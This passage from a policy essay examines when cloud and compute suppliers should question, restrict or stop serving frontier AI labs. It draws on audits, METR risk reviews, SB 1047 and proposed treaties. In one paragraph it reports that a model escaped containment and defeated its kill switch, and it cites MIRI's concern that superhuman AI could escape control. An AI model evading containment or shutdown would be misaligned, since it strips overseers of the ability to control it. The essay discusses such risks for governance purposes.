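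Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The accord's main value to a supplier would be the audits of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also signed. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. A host with a $100 billion contract could address this by making a summary of each audit a condition of the next extension.

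In December 2026 Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. LaCasse presents them as principles for developers in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Like the accord, they concern how companies develop and apply AI rather than whom they supply.

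### When should the news change a supplier's decision?

A supplier needs much less evidence to ask a lab questions than to close its account. Asking takes little effort and rarely hurts anyone, while a sudden cut-off could interrupt a hospital that relies on the lab's model and stop all the lab's work, including its safety research. So a newspaper report based on anonymous staff accounts is enough reason to ask the lab what happened and on which machines, but not to cut off its computing.

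METR's October review would support a stronger response, but not a cut-off, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. METR's doubts were about the next, more capable models. A host that took these doubts seriously could keep serving the lab's existing models but refuse to add capacity for a much larger training run until the lab answered METR's criticisms. The host's usage data would be enough to enforce this limit.

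A supplier should also look at what the lab did after the warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI then announced a broad release but at first limited the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A supplier has less reason to step in when a lab slows down, explains why and changes its safeguards than when a lab carries on as before, though the supplier may still think that either lab did too little.

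A supplier can much more easily justify stopping if a lab hides incidents from it, refuses any outside review, or keeps training a model after the lab's own evaluators have said they cannot contain it. In each case, the supplier can no longer say that the lab is dealing with the problem. It does not need proof that a catastrophe would follow before it stops. The tenants in the flats would not have wanted the firework maker's supplier to keep delivering gunpowder until somebody proved it would explode.

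A supplier can also be too lenient. If each warning leads only to another question, it can keep asking for years while the models become more powerful. It can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it stop and telling the lab. For example, a host that says in January that it will suspend training capacity after a second undisclosed break-in will find it harder to justify continuing after a third in June.

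### Models that can outlast a cut-off

An air force without maintenance loses flying hours with every missed inspection, but a trained model does not wear out. It can also be copied quickly. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which fill about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could copy them in roughly 15 minutes. Unit 8200 reportedly moved a far larger store of recordings off Microsoft's cloud within days. Training a large model takes months and many thousands of chips, but a few servers can run one copy.

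A host that provides the machines to train a model is rather like a company that sells a jet, because the lab can take the finished model elsewhere, and closing its account will not undo the host's contribution. Running the model afterwards is more like maintenance, because the host contributes to its use only while it keeps providing machines. Serving millions of customers takes an enormous amount of hardware, so cutting off the lab later could greatly reduce how widely a dangerous model was used. But it could not reliably stop the lab, or a thief, from using the model on a small scale.

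If the supplier's contribution becomes irreversible when training finishes, the supplier should review its customer most closely before a major training run begins, even if the contract has six years left. The contract's expiry date may therefore be the wrong time for a review, and the model's release would also be too late. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and other internal work, with no plans to release it. Any risk from such use begins long before customers see the model.

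If a lab's own controls fail, its host may still be able to cut power to the machines, which would stop every copy of the model running there. TechSpot reported in 2026 that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Cutting the power would not stop a copy that had already reached someone else's servers, but being able to do it is a reason for a cautious host to stay rather than leave early over vaguer worries, provided it has agreed with the lab how to shut the machines down and has practised doing so.

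### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

BAE Systems earns fees from the Saudi air force but does not own a share of it. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so they profit if the lab grows as well as from the compute it buys. That brings them a little closer to sharing its purpose, because they want the lab to succeed, and success currently means building more capable models quickly. They do not want a catastrophe, so on Lepora and Goodin's account they share the lab's ambition without any wish to do harm. The investment matters more as a source of bias, because an investor that admits its lab is reckless may lose part of its own wealth. It may also give the supplier more influence, since a company listens to its large shareholders.

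Competition, though, can discourage a supplier from acting on safety concerns. Google and SpaceX both host Anthropic and build rival models. If either cut Anthropic off on safety grounds, it would remove a competitor, and many people would doubt its sincerity even if the evidence was good. A rival could also use safety reviews to learn about a lab's plans, a concern Anthropic already raises in its prospectus. An honest host might therefore do nothing, fearing that nobody would believe its reasons.

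A host that refuses capacity to a lab because of some danger should be willing to stop its own work if it finds the same danger there. Google can be compared with its customer Anthropic because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside both companies, as well as Meta and OpenAI. If Google let an outside group like METR apply one standard to itself and Anthropic, its decisions about Anthropic would be easier to trust. The conflict of interest would remain, though, because Google would still choose when to ask for a review.

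### Too few people with the power to stop

If the large compute suppliers all acted on their responsibility, a few executives could decide which labs were allowed to exist. That would be a drawback even if they decided wisely. In 2017 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, ended its service to a neo-Nazi site and then told his staff, "No one should have that power." Cutting off a neo-Nazi site is a far easier decision than cutting off a lab whose research some experts think essential and others think reckless.

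Suppliers already use this power, however, when they decide which labs get scarce machines. If they refuse to consider safety, their decisions still aren't neutral, because they then depend on price, friendship and shareholdings. The worry about concentrated power is a better argument for limiting how suppliers decide than for supplying everyone. Except in an emergency, it would help if suppliers published their criteria, gave labs notice and let them reply.

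In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities in AI development, including keeping records, checking what customers do and sometimes enforcing rules. Governments would write the rules, and providers would act as intermediaries for regulators. This avoids much of Prince's problem, but it gives less guidance where a government has written no rules, which is the usual situation for American labs.

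A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. Operators would have had to check returning customers again before each such use. This would have come very close to making renewable responsibility a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

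The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI could escape control, goes much further and proposes a treaty. As described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would have states monitor training runs above one threshold and prohibit them above a higher one. This would address the problem of replacement better than any supplier could alone, because a lab could not move to a host in another signatory country. But the treaty would take years to negotiate, if states ever agreed to it, and suppliers have to decide about next year's capacity now.

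Governments can also push in the opposite direction. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safeguards and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A host might face similar treatment if it withdrew from a lab the government wanted to succeed. The episode also shows that a customer can quickly replace one model with another. Replacing a host's largest cluster takes much longer, so the argument that someone else would supply the customer anyway is weaker for a dedicated host than it was for Anthropic.

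### What to ask at each renewal

A supplier that took renewable responsibility seriously would usually have modest duties. Before extending a contract, delivering a large block of new capacity or supporting a major training run, it would find out what had changed since its last decision. It would read the lab's latest risk report and any outside review, and ask about incidents on its own machines. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the contract would then decide whether to continue, continue with conditions or stop, and record the reasons. The supplier would also refuse terms that prevented it from stopping. A routine check would be enough for a small experiment on an hourly account.

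SpaceX will face such a decision in January 2027, when it can first give Anthropic notice. By then it will have had METR's review for more than two months and the staff's reported fears for more than one. SpaceX is also Anthropic's rival and may want the machines back, so outsiders would struggle to tell a safety decision from a commercial one unless it published its reasons. If SpaceX has read the review and the reported fears and does not give notice then, it will have chosen to keep supplying Anthropic, and on the renewable view it will be answerable for what its machines do next.
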